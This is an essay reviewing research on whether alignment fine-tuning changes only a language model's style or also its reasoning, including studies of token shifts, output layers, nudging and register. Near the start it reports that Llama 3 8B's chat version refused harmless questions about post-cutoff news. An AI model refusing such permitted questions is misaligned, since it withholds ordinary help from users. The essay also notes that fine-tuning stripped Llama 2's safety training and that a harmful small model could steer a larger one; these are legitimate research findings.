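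The study also tested whether fine-tuning helps a model use facts it could not have learned in pre-training. The researchers collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff of Llama 3 8B's training data, and wrote two questions about each. For the news that Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, the direct question asked for the artist, and the multi-hop question asked for the artist's father. The researchers compared the base model with a version fine-tuned on multi-hop questions that contained no news from after the cutoff.

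| How the model received the new fact | Base: direct | Base: multi-hop | Fine-tuned: direct | Fine-tuned: multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| Training on the events | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| In the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

When the prompt included the relevant fact, the base model answered about a third of the multi-hop questions correctly and the fine-tuned model answered 71%. Fine-tuning had evidently taught the model something useful other than facts about 2023. A defender of LIMA could reply that fine-tuning had taught a format, because the training answers first state the relevant event and then work through the steps. A model trained on LIMA's examples instead answered 48% correctly, again with the fact in the prompt. General assistant tuning therefore accounts for over a third of the gain, and practice at this kind of question accounts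 for the rest.

The researchers left out Meta's own chat version of Llama 3 8B because it firmly refused to answer questions about events after its training cutoff, and their attempts to train the refusals away damaged the model. In this case, fine-tuning determined whether the user got an answer.

All of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning of 2023 and 2024 models. The study does not cover preference tuning or reinforcement learning, which now make up much of the training that improves reasoning.

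### What a new output layer can recover

The results above separate style from reasoning by the kind of error. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) separate them by location in the network. A language model passes text through a stack of layers that combine information from different tokens, and the result at each position is a list of numbers, the hidden state. A last matrix, W, converts the hidden state into a score for every possible next token:

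scores = W f(x),

where x is the text so far and f stands for all the layers before the last. Changing f can change how the model relates one part of the text to another. Changing W can only alter which words the model picks on the basis of a hidden state that stays the same. Chen and colleagues call knowledge superficial if a change to W is enough to supply it.

They froze f in the base model and trained an adjustment to W so that the base model's next-token probabilities came as close as possible, in KL divergence, to those of the chat model. They used the chat model's own probabilities as the target, instead of new example answers, so that the adjustment would contain only what alignment had already taught the chat model. For Llama 2, the results were:

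| Test | Model size | Base | Base with new output layer | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics solved (GSM8K) | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmful answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

On these tests, safety was entirely superficial by this definition. The new output layer recovered an average of 58% of the chat models' improvement in mathematics.

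In one of the mathematics problems, Toula buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen small cupcakes at $80 and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and correctly calculated the three subtotals as $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894. The chat model set out the same steps and reached the right total, $694. The new output layer changed the wording, and this brought in the right method but not the correct addition, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a deeper ability to combine information from across the text. One wrong sum could be chance, but the gap of nine or ten percentage points across the whole benchmark is harder to explain that way.

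The changes that the output layer did capture also transferred easily between models. A variant of the method fits a linear map to the base model's highest token scores instead of its hidden states. A map fitted on the 7-billion-parameter model and attached to the 13-billion one removed nearly all harmful answers and raised its mathematics score from 6.6% to 16.8%. After further fine-tuning destroyed the 7-billion-parameter chat model's safety training, it answered 96% of harmful requests, and attaching the map reduced this to 8%. Much of Llama 2's safety training seems to have consisted of a fairly uniform shift in word choice.

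Chen and colleagues drew the training questions for the new layer from the same four benchmarks they used for testing, so the safety result may not hold for other kinds of harmful requests. They also warn that a model with only superficial knowledge could seem aligned and still fail in complicated cases.

### Form from SFT, reasoning from reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) assigns style and ability to different stages of training. The researchers trained a small base model, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, on training sets containing deliberately corrupted worked solutions to GSM8K problems. A program inserted a mistake into a solution, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried the wrong number through to the end. The researchers created 361 training sets by varying the kind of mistake, its position,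 the share of corrupted solutions, and whether the final answer matched the working. After SFT on each set, they used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to reward correct final answers.

Accuracy in this study is the share of problems for which at least one of two attempts was right. After SFT alone, it was 43.6% when the training solutions were correct and 13.8% when all of them were corrupted. After GRPO, it was about 60% in both cases. Across the 361 training sets, a model's accuracy after SFT was practically uncorrelated with its accuracy after GRPO.

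The researchers then removed almost all the reasoning from the SFT data. Each "form-only" example was a bare sum in the standard layout, with a question, a line of working and a marked answer. In the incorrect version, the arithmetic was also wrong, with 655 plus 115 given as 26, for example.

| Training before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| SFT on the correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7% |
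| SFT on 8 correct form-only examples | 60.9% |
| SFT on 8 incorrect form-only examples | 69.3% |

The model can't have learned arithmetic from eight incorrect sums. Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT supplies the form of a solution and that reinforcement learning then develops the reasoning. They suggest that full solutions did worse than most sets of form-only examples because long training on one way of solving problems leaves less room to explore others. I see no explanation like this for why eight incorrect sums worked better than eight correct ones. The difference may be variation between training runs.

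Form may contribute less than the results suggest. The test accepted only answers placed after an exact marker, and the model trained without SFT formatted its solutions badly, so some of its failures may have been formatting errors. With 32 attempts per problem instead of two, that model reached 80.1%, and SFT of any kind added less than ten percentage points. All the results come from one small model and one set of school problems, and larger base models may need even less help with form.

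LIMA's account fits the SFT stage well here. But if "alignment" includes reinforcement learning, as it does for current models, the whole process improves reasoning as well as format.

### New ability or easier access

None of these experiments shows that the improved ability is new. A model may do better after fine-tuning because it has learned to do something it could not do before, or because it now reliably does something it could already do occasionally.

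Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in a newsletter on AI research, defends the second explanation but rejects the word "superficial". It compares a base model to the chassis and engine that a Formula 1 team has at the start of the season. The team then makes the car much faster by improving its aerodynamics, and post-training similarly extracts and amplifies behaviour already latent in the base model. The essay's main evidence is the efficiency of reinforcement learning. One earlier project improved a model's mathematics with up to 14.3 million supervised examples, but reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems achieved much more, which would be surprising if the model were learning mathematics from scratch. A long chain of reasoning is a style in one sense, but the model solves more problems when it writes one.

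Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who define the hypothesis by the length of the program needed to reach a given score, answer two of the critics. In response to *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, they argue that continued improvement is the wrong test, because some tasks may need arbitrarily large amounts of information for the highest scores. In their view, the hypothesis should predict only that a small amount of added information is enough for a high score, not that a model will reach its maximum after a few examples.

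This reply successfully defends the revised hypothesis. Even the full training set for school mathematics came to about 30 million bits in their experiments, or under 4 megabytes, which is tiny compared with the terabytes of pre-training text. But the reply also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since it sets no limit on how much information still counts as small. It also does not account for the finding that format stops improving long before reasoning does, which suggests that the later examples mainly taught something other than format.

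Chen and colleagues call knowledge superficial only if a linear change to the output layer can reach it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues retrained the output layer of Olmo3-7B in the same way and found that the result was less compact and less accurate than their best programs. They also consider the output layer an arbitrary cutoff. I find this persuasive because a short prompt affects the computation in every layer. Its effect could therefore be deep by Chen and colleagues' definition, even though prompts such as URIAL are among the best evidence for the superficial view.

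An arbitrary boundary can still mark a real difference. If two models lay out the same calculation but get different totals, they differ in more than style. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how much information an adaptation adds, while their critics ask what kind of change it makes. Both sides could be right about their own question, because an adaptation of a few kilobytes could be enough to make a model reason better.

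### The argument from register

The linguistic objection applies even if fine-tuning gives a model no new abilities. According to Yang and Carpuat, Biber and Conrad hold that the linguistic features of a register are always functional. Research articles, for example, have many nouns and prepositions because writers need to pack information into few words.

Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows.

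1. Features are frequent in a register because they help texts of that kind to do their work.
2. A text with markedly different frequencies therefore does different work, or does the same work less well.
3. Alignment fine-tuning changes the frequencies.
4. So it changes what the model's texts do, even if the topic and the facts stay the same.

Grieve (2023) argues that individual authors write in slightly different registers. This partly undermines the claim that fine-tuning changes only style, in the sense of personal habits that serve no purpose in the situation. For example, if one novelist uses more past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns than another, these counts can identify her, but they may also reflect that she narrates more and describes less. If such habits generally have explanations like this, then a chat model's wording isn't harmless just because we call it "style".

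Milička and colleagues use this reasoning to interpret their comparison of base and chat models. They prefer Biber's dimensions to lists of favourite words because past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are unlikely to drop together by coincidence, and a joint drop means that the text has become less narrative. They suspect that alignment fine-tuning "flattened" the base model, which could imitate many kinds of people, into a problem-solving assistant that cannot, though they call this impression subjective and in need of testing. The loss would matter to novelists who write with a model and to the many people who treat one as a friend or therapist, since a register that suits technical help may suit those conversations badly.

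One example comes from a memoir about the meaning of hope. Its writer recalls using the word almost as an apology, when she did not trust herself to deliver. A Llama model continued the passage in much the same tone and kept her fear of committing herself. GPT-4.5 continued with a hope that was "brave, grounding, life-giving". The extra adjectives change more than its style, because they turn a hesitant reflection into something closer to an inspirational talk. However, this is only one passage, and the two systems do not share a base model, so fine-tuning may not be the cause.

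Nieth and colleagues similarly argue that any text that departs from the patterns of its register will seem unnatural and may therefore fail in its purpose. They concede that the content of such a text can still be correct. They also note that the texts closest to human writing on their measure need not be factually accurate or tell a convincing story.

Neither study tested whether the linguistic features affect readers. Both measured how much language models' texts differ from human texts, and inferred from linguistic theory that the difference matters. That theory is based on human writers, who adjust their language to their purpose. A chat model's habits may have another origin. If raters preferred answers with more adjectives, training would make adjectives more frequent whether or not they helped anyone. Step 1 of the argument would then explain the human frequencies but not the model's,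 although the difference might still affect readers.

### A medical sentence with and without its hedge

Hedges are the clearest case in which a change of register can change a claim. Consider two versions of an invented sentence from a health website:

- "This drug may reduce the risk of stroke."
- "This drug reduces the risk of stroke."

They share a topic and nearly all their words. To see whether they make the same claim, suppose the only evidence is a trial in which 1,000 patients took the drug and 1,000 took a placebo. Thirty patients had a stroke in the drug group and 40 in the placebo group, so the observed risk was a quarter lower with the drug. But the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.47 to 1.19, so the results are compatible with a drug that halves the risk or one that raises it by almost a fifth.

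The trial supports the first sentence but not the second. A patient who read the second might reasonably give up another treatment for this drug. If fine-tuning removed the hedge, it would change what the text says, even though the grammatical change might involve only one modal verb. Adding a hedge can also mislead. "Smoking may cause lung cancer" wrongly suggests that the evidence still leaves room for doubt.

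The word "might" can also make advice more polite without expressing a probability, as in "You might want to take it with food". "Take it with food" gives the same advice more bluntly. Counting modal verbs would not distinguish this change from the one in the example about strokes.

### Changes of grammar that leave the claim alone

The obvious reply is that most of Biber's features are not hedges. Writers can turn an active sentence into a passive, or a verb into a noun, and say the same thing. These invented examples show how far that is true:

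| Change | Before | After | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction expanded | "It doesn't interact with alcohol." | "It does not interact with alcohol." | None |
| Verb turned into a noun | "Her temperature rose after the operation." | "There was a rise in her temperature after the operation." | None |
| Passive that names the agent | "A nurse gave the wrong dose." | "The wrong dose was given by a nurse." | None |
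| Passive without an agent | "A nurse gave the wrong dose." | "The wrong dose was given." | No longer says who gave it |
| Hedge removed | "The drug may reduce the risk." | "The drug reduces the risk." | Stronger |

The first three rows support the reply. In each, the tone changes and perhaps the ease of reading, but anyone who accepts one version has to accept the other. The passive without an agent can change more than that, since it can leave out the person responsible.

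Experiments on rewriting give the reply some support. Yang and Carpuat had a small Llama chat model analyse the register of a sample text along Biber's dimensions and then rewrite another text to match it. They tested this on Reddit posts, formal and informal sentences, and medical abstracts to be rewritten as plain-language summaries. Their method preserved meaning much better than earlier prompts did, and matched the target style about as well or better. This suggests that register and meaning can vary largely independently.

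The support is weakest for medicine, where it would matter most. For the posts and the formality task, the researchers mainly scored whether meaning was preserved by checking if each version implied the other, which should in principle catch a lost hedge such as "may". For the medical abstracts, they plotted success as single-word overlap with a reference summary, a score that would hardly change if a "may" were missing.

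The functional argument therefore does not hold for every shift in register. Depending on the feature and the sentence, a shift can change a claim, a relationship with the reader, or nothing important. But the reply does not defend the superficial view in general either. That would require evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes the harmless features, which cannot come from the definition of style.

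### Where the three views part

Below, "the selection view" means the view that fine-tuning selects a way of writing, "the ability view" means the view that it improves reasoning, and "the functional view" means the linguists' view. These views lead to different expectations on four points.

On the selection view, a chat model has changed little if it mostly picks the tokens the base model ranks highest. The ability view gives more weight to the consequences of each change, since a single digit separates $694 from $894. The functional view applies the same point to words such as "may", and adds that a small change repeated in every answer can shift the register of everything a model writes.

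If fine-tuning selects a register that the base model already knew, the text should shift toward the features of a helpful written answer, and a suitable prompt should be able to bring back other registers. Milička and colleagues suspect a more lasting loss, in which the assistant's grammar also appears in fiction and memoir. The ability view predicts less about which features change, except for words such as "wait", which Li, Yang and colleagues found at the points where reasoning models differ from ordinary ones.

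If the selection view is right, a chat model should keep the base model's facts, subjects and opinions. Evidence that fine-tuning changes the positions a model takes, or the events in its stories, would count against this view. If the functional view is right, at least some claims should change along with their grammar. On the ability view, a larger share of correct answers is already a change in content, though not necessarily in opinions or values.

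**How far safety training generalises.** If safety training teaches only the wording of refusals, it should work on requests that resemble the training examples and fail on unfamiliar ones. If it improves a model's judgement of what is harmful, it should also work in new situations, and more or better training should make it work in more of them. The functional view makes no firm prediction, because the grammar of a refusal does not indicate whether the model will refuse the next request.

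## What a count of changed tokens can and cannot show

Lin and colleagues found that about 8% of a Llama 2 chat model's tokens were not among the base model's three most likely choices, and concluded that tuning changes little except style. This conclusion depends on two unsafe assumptions: that agreement on the next token means the two models would behave alike, and that the tokens on which they disagree are unimportant.

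### Agreement on a text the base model did not write

The base model predicts each token from the chat model's answer so far, so low divergence late in an answer shows that the base model will continue an assistant's register once it is established, but not that it would start in that register without the chat model's text.

Suppose developers trained a model to answer every English question in French. Once an answer began with a few French words, the base model would also rank French words highest, so most of the shifted tokens would come at the start. There might be five in a 200-token answer, or 2.5%, even though a reader who knew no French would find every answer useless.

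Base models do badly when they have to start an answer on their own. The Llama 2 7B base model's answers to bare questions scored far lower than the chat model's, even though the two models' token choices agree closely. Lin and colleagues observed that base models repeat the question, invent new ones, add background to the question, or answer in a way people dislike.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures a model's branching factor, the exponential of the entropy, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The factor is 12 when a model divides its probability evenly among 12 tokens, and 1 when it is certain of the next token. Alignment fine-tuning typically reduced the factor two- to fivefold overall, and up to tenfold at the start of an answer, from about 12 to 1.2.

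The branching factor also tends to fall as a text grows longer. Two models may therefore agree late in an answer partly because the preceding text leaves few likely next tokens. But the superficial view gets some support from the study's conclusion that tuning steers the model towards predictable paths already present in the base model.

A count based on ranks misses this kind of narrowing. Suppose the base model gives "Solar" a 15% probability as the first word and splits the other 85% fairly evenly among eleven alternatives, while the chat model gives "Solar" 95%. Both models rank "Solar" first, so the position counts as unshifted, even though the base model would usually write something else.

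### How much a few tokens can weigh

Assume that a chat model writes a 200-token answer with 14 shifted positions, or 7%, and that the base model gives the chosen token a probability of 0.02 at each of them. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The 14 shifted positions contribute

0.02¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²⁴,

or about 79 bits, since each of them costs log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits. If the base model gives 0.9 to each of the other 186 tokens, those cost only about 28 bits together. The shifted 7% of the answer then accounts for nearly three quarters of its improbability.

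The base model would practically never write this exact answer by chance. That is limited evidence of a difference between the models, because the base model would rarely write any other particular 200-token text either, and an answer that began with "Hi" instead of "Hello" might do just as well. But small differences between models do add up over a text. *Sparse but Critical* explains that the KL divergence between two models over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each position, so an average of 0.1 per token comes to 20 over 200 tokens.

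The same 79 bits can also support the superficial view. With the arithmetic coding that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used, the 14 tokens would take up less than ten bytes. So an answer can be wildly improbable for the base model and still need very little added information. (Ten bytes would cover only this one answer, though. A rule that picks suitable tokens for every question would need more.)

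Neither calculation shows whether the shifted tokens affect the outcome, but swapping them does. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team improved a base model's AIME solutions by substituting a few tokens from an RLVR model. They also did the reverse, having the RLVR model write the solutions and using the base model's token only where the two disagreed strongly.

| RLVR recipe and problem set | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
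|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

The base model alone scored about 8% on the 2024 problems and 5% on those from 2025. The RLVR models therefore lost their whole advantage, although they still produced about nine tenths of the tokens or more. Most of the replacements were sensible in context, and some would look interchangeable with the originals to a human reader. Accuracy fell gradually as the team allowed more replacements, and even the first few measurably reduced it, so a correct solution apparently depends on a few dozen tokens together rather than on any single one.

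### Which words count as style

Lin and colleagues put "cannot" and "sorry" in the same stylistic group as "Hello" and "Thank". A count of shifted tokens gives "cannot" the same weight as "Hello", even though "cannot" can reverse what an answer does. If a user asks for help unlocking a phone, an answer that starts with "I can help you with that" goes on to give instructions, but one that starts with "I cannot help you with that" does not.

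Researchers also disagree about discourse markers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examine shifted tokens in mathematics. They class "But" and "So" as logical words and treat changes to them as changes to reasoning. Lin and colleagues class "However" as style. Each group could be right about its own texts. "However" introduces a routine caution in "However, you should consult a doctor", while "But" rejects a step in a proof in "But 7 does not divide 30".

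*Sparse but Critical* lists even "the" among the most frequent tokens at positions where the base and RLVR models differ strongly, although they barely differ at most occurrences of the word. The paper concludes that a token's identity matters less than its role in the solution. A list of changed tokens is therefore weak evidence about whether a change is stylistic. A better test would be to replace the token, let the model finish the answer, and compare the claims in the two versions.

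### Borrowing the tokens from a small model

Defenders of the superficial view have a good reply to much of this. If a short prompt or a much smaller model can supply the shifted tokens, the base model must already have been able to write everything else. URIAL uses a prompt with three example answers. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) tested the use of a much smaller model, with models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and OLMo families that are now well out of date.

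They based their method on the finding that base models tend to give their most likely token a low probability at positions where chat models would choose a different one. On school mathematics problems, when Llama 2 70B gave its most likely token a probability below 0.1, its chat version chose a different token more than 90% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.5 caught over 80% of the positions where the two models differed, while flagging only 11% of all positions.

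1. The large base model writes until the probability of its best next token drops below a threshold, set at 0.4 for Llama 2 and 0.3 for the other two families.
2. A small chat model reads the question and the answer so far, and supplies the next word.
3. The base model carries on from there until it is unsure again.
4. If the small model, looking a few tokens ahead, would end the answer, the program adds its ending and stops.

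In one example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 are called back. On its own, the base model, Llama 2 70B, immediately answered that 21 students didn't make the cut. When a smaller chat model supplied the opening "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", the base model worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 17.

Averaged over 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the scores were:

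| Family | Large base model | Small chat model | Large base model with nudging | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The small chat model usually supplied about 10% of the tokens, mostly formatting and transitions. The improvement over the large base model exaggerates the effect of nudging, because a base model given a bare instruction often fails to answer usably. Nudging beat the small chat model, a fairer comparison, by 9 to 15 points. Replacing the small model with a bigger one helped little, whereas using a bigger base model helped a lot.

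One task, joining the last letters of several words, gives the defenders especially clear support. The large Gemma base model solved 6.7% of these problems and the small chat model 4.7%, but together they solved 86.0%, slightly more than the large chat model's 82.0%. The small model almost never succeeded by itself, so it can hardly have contributed the skill. It must have brought out something the base model could already do.

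The words borrowed in nudging can still be important, even though they are few. GPT-4o, as judge, rated the base models as much safer with nudging, so a small share of words could move a large model from harmful answers to acceptable ones. Fei and colleagues warn that a small model trained to produce harmful content could steer a large one in the same way. The chat model that supplies the words also has billions of parameters, so it isn't a small amount of added information like URIAL's one-page prompt. The experiment is better evidence that the large base model already had the ability than that selecting it takes little added information.

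Fei and colleagues also found a case where tuning seems to have changed the answer itself. In the coin-flip task, a coin starts in a known position, several people either flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say which side is up at the end. The large chat models tended to reply that the chance was 50%. Llama 2 70B's chat version scored 38.3%, while the nudged base model scored 57.4%. Fei and colleagues use "alignment" mainly to mean following instructions, and they leave open how far nudging would help with human values or false claims.

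### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The share of shifted tokens does not measure how much a model has learned, because a method that shifts fewer tokens can improve a model more. In *The Imitation Game*, SFT on reasoning problems shifted 5.5% of tokens, while GRPO shifted only 0.2%. Yet the average mathematics score of the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 64.2 to 65.0 with SFT and to 69.0 with GRPO. GRPO also scored higher on the two 8-billion-parameter models, but by only 0.3 and 1.2 points.

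The researchers attribute the difference to what the models learn from each method. They rewrote programming-contest problems as everyday stories with worked solutions, and SFT trained the models to reproduce such solutions. They say much of the SFT shift concerns what to say and how to present it, which is why words such as "input" and "simplified" appear. GRPO rewarded correct answers, and its few shifted tokens include "total" and "operation", which are closer to the calculation.

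The contrast in counts is more convincing than the contrast in vocabulary, because the GRPO list contains "original", "real" and "defined", which have no obvious link to arithmetic, and the SFT list contains "mathematical" and "sequence". The methods themselves would also produce some difference in counts. SFT trains a model to imitate text that another system wrote, while GRPO reinforces answers the model already produces and, in this study, adds a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

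Huan and colleagues made a similar comparison starting from a true base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one version with SFT and another with reinforcement learning, using the same mathematics questions. For SFT, they used correct solutions that a larger Qwen3 model wrote without its long "thinking" mode. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. The table includes MATH-500 (competition problems) and IFEval (the test of checkable instructions).

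| Measure | Base | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from base, MATH-500 | – | 0.372 | 0.084 |
| KL divergence from base, IFEval | – | 0.283 | 0.019 |
| Average change in token rank | – | 10.6 | 0.98 |
| Score on MATH-500 | 60.4 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| Score on AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| Score on IFEval | 69.2 | 41.4 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning improved the model's mathematics much more, even though it changed the model much less. A second SFT version, trained on solutions from the thinking mode, nearly matched the reinforcement-learning version on AIME 2024 with 52.0, but scored only 42.3 on IFEval.

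One test prompt illustrates how mathematics training could damage instruction following. The user asks for a resignation email to his boss, with a title in double angular brackets. In the reinforcement learning model's answer, 14 tokens had changed rank, including the brackets. In an SFT model's answer, 158 had, including "Hmm", "Alternatively" and several uses of "Wait", which belong to the working of a mathematics problem. These counts are totals, not shares of all tokens, so a longer answer raises them, but the SFT model had clearly carried the register of mathematical working into a task where it was no use.

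### Uses of the count

The count is most useful for comparing two ways of training the same model on the same prompts. It measures how widely each one changes the model's predictions, and widespread changes on tasks unrelated to the training are a warning of side effects, as with IFEval. Percentages from different studies are much harder to compare because the starting models, the prompts and the definition of a shift vary.

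Researchers can also use token comparisons to decide where to intervene. The Qwen Pilot Team could limit its tests to a few dozen tokens per solution, out of hundreds, only because it had first selected them by divergence. The change in accuracy then showed how much those tokens mattered, which no count could have predicted. To compare the register of whole answers, researchers have to let the base model write its own text, so that its grammar and claims can differ from the chat model's from the first word.

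## Which grammatical features differ between base and chat models

Corpus studies count grammatical features in text that the models generate. In the studies that include both kinds of model, base models use most grammatical features at close to human rates, while chat models tend to write dense, noun-heavy prose. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from alignment fine-tuning, because base and chat models usually receive different prompts.

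### Participial clauses, nominalizations and passives

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) ran the continuation test on 12,000 English texts from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. The models had to add about 500 words in the same style, tone and diction, and the researchers compared the results with the real texts on 66 Biber features. They tested six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the base and chat versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B. They used a second collection of 12,000 texts as a check.

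GPT-4o differed from the human writers most clearly on features like these (the examples other than the first and third are invented):

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "leaning on his agility" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That she won surprised us" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalization | "destruction", "consumption" | 2.1 times |
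| Phrasal coordination | "forests and rivers" | 1.9 times |
| Passive without an agent | "The window was broken" | about half |

Participial clauses had the largest effect size of the four grammatical features that GPT-4o overused, with a Cohen's d of 1.38 (0.8 conventionally counts as large). One GPT-4o sentence has two such clauses: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows."

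All four chat models overused the first four features. They used participial clauses at two to five times the human rate and nominalizations at one and a half to two times. The Llama base models were much closer to human rates. Within each pair, the larger and smaller models mostly differed from human text in the same ways. OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o, so only the Llama models can be compared before and after alignment fine-tuning. The figure of 5.3 therefore does not measure the effect of tuning on GPT-4o.

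Alignment fine-tuning is unlikely to be the main cause of differences from human writing that already appear in base models. All four Llama models, including the base models, joined clauses with words like "and" more often than the human writers did, and used downtoners such as "barely" and "nearly" less often. The two GPT-4o models did the opposite.

The sample also leaves out refusals, one of the plainest effects of safety training. Reinhart and colleagues kept a text only if all six models had given a usable continuation, which reduced the main collection from 12,000 texts to 8,290 and the second to 9,615. Some of the discarded answers were refusals and others were too short to use. Refusals differ from human continuations in both grammar and content, so excluding them makes the chat models look more human than they would across all 12,000 texts. Violent and sexual passages probably prompted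 many of the refusals. If so, the study has little evidence about how chat models write on those subjects.

### Human averages, unusual combinations

Reinhart and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could identify the source of a text from its Biber features alone. The seven possible sources were human writers and the six models. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. When it was wrong, it mostly confused two sizes of the same model. It misclassified only 4.2% of the models' texts as human and 9.8% of the human texts as written by a model.

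When the task was only to distinguish human writing from one model's, the classifier was typically 93 to 98% accurate, even when trained on one collection and tested on the other. A simpler classifier, which adds up a weighted score for each feature, did about as well on the chat models but reached only about 75% on the Llama base models.

The base models' texts therefore still differ from human ones. Their average feature rates look human, but the features occur in unusual combinations, which the random forest can use and the simpler classifier cannot. This may be partly because base models tend to repeat themselves. One text by the smaller Llama contained the name Deborah 308 times.

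The researchers then applied the random forests to scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5. Those trained on text from chat models did better than chance, while those trained on text from base models scored 50%, which is chance level. Chat models from different companies evidently share some grammatical patterns. The result provides little evidence about whether base models also share patterns with each other, because GPT-3.5 is a chat model.

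### Shifts along Biber's dimensions

Milička and colleagues compared 16 models in various settings on all six of Biber's dimensions. For each text, they subtracted the dimension score of the model's continuation from that of the real second part, and then averaged over all texts. The raw averages are hard to compare across dimensions, because human texts themselves drift more on some dimensions than on others. The researchers therefore divided each average by the standard error of the difference between the two human parts:

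b = average of (human second part − model's continuation) / standard error of (human second part − human first part).

For example, if a model's continuations score 6 points below the human texts on average and the standard error is 0.4, then b is 15. On a dimension with a standard error of 0.2, the same gap would give 30. To rank the models, the researchers combined the six values into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares.

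A standard error describes the uncertainty of an average and shrinks as the number of texts grows. A value of 15 therefore does not mean that the model's texts lie 15 times as far from their originals as human texts normally do. The measure works for ranking models on the same texts, but not for comparing results from different collections.

The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts. Its overall shift was about as large as the difference between the two parts of the human texts. OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 also came close, especially on dimension 3, although its average shifts on dimensions 1, 2 and 4 were statistically significant.

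Most models moved towards informational prose on dimension 1, explicit reference on dimension 3 and non-abstract information on dimension 5. This agrees with the counts of individual features, since using more nominalizations and fewer passives tends to move a model in these directions.

Dimension 2, which separates narrative from non-narrative text, barely changed, but chat models may still narrate differently from people. In Biber's loadings, past-tense verbs and present participial clauses both raise the narrative score. If a chat model uses fewer past-tense verbs and more present participial clauses, the two changes partly cancel out, so its score can be close to that of human text even though its grammar differs.

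On some texts, continuations by the chat version of Llama 3.1 all scored about −30 on dimension 1, far below typical academic prose, and about 7.5 on dimension 4, whatever the original was like. Milička and colleagues call this a complete failure on those texts. The cluster suggests that the model gives a stock kind of response to some prompts, which is a different problem from writing slightly denser prose everywhere. The average gap between the two Llama models combines both problems.

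The researchers found a different pattern when they compared GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode with its ordinary chat version. On dimensions 1 and 2, the two versions differed mainly in fiction, including humour, mystery and romance, and hardly at all in press and academic texts. However, the completion version had also undergone RLHF, so the comparison is between two tuned versions and is not good evidence that tuning affects fiction most.

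The long ChatGPT system prompt shifted GPT-3.5 similarly in every genre, and far enough to put it near the bottom of the English ranking. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, had no systematic effect, with one exception. GPT-3.5 in completion mode did very well at temperature 1 but came second to last at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token.

All the models did worse in Czech, for which the researchers used a separate scheme of 137 features and eight dimensions. The best Czech result, from Claude 3 Opus, was an overall shift of about 40, which even the worst models in English barely exceeded. The two scales differ slightly, since eight equal shifts give a total about 15% larger than six, and the standard errors come from different texts. But some models missed the human level on all eight Czech dimensions, while none missed it on all six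 in English. The Czech results offer no evidence about tuning, because neither the base nor the chat version of Llama produced usable Czech, and Milička and colleagues conclude that no base model really works in the language.

### Writing from a description of the situation

In the continuation test, a chat model has 500 words of human prose to imitate. Nieth and colleagues replaced this prose with a description of the situation and had seven chat models write conversations, introductions to research papers, how-to articles, short stories and news reports. They then used MMD to compare 600 texts per register with human ones.

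Every model was outside the range of human variation in every register. Conversation was among the hardest registers to match, with distances many times larger than those for how-to articles, and all seven models wrote dialogue that was less involved than human speech. This is probably partly because the human texts were transcripts of real talk, whereas the models had to write a conversation. A playwright would also leave out most false starts and half-finished sentences, so dialogue written by humans would have been a fairer comparison.

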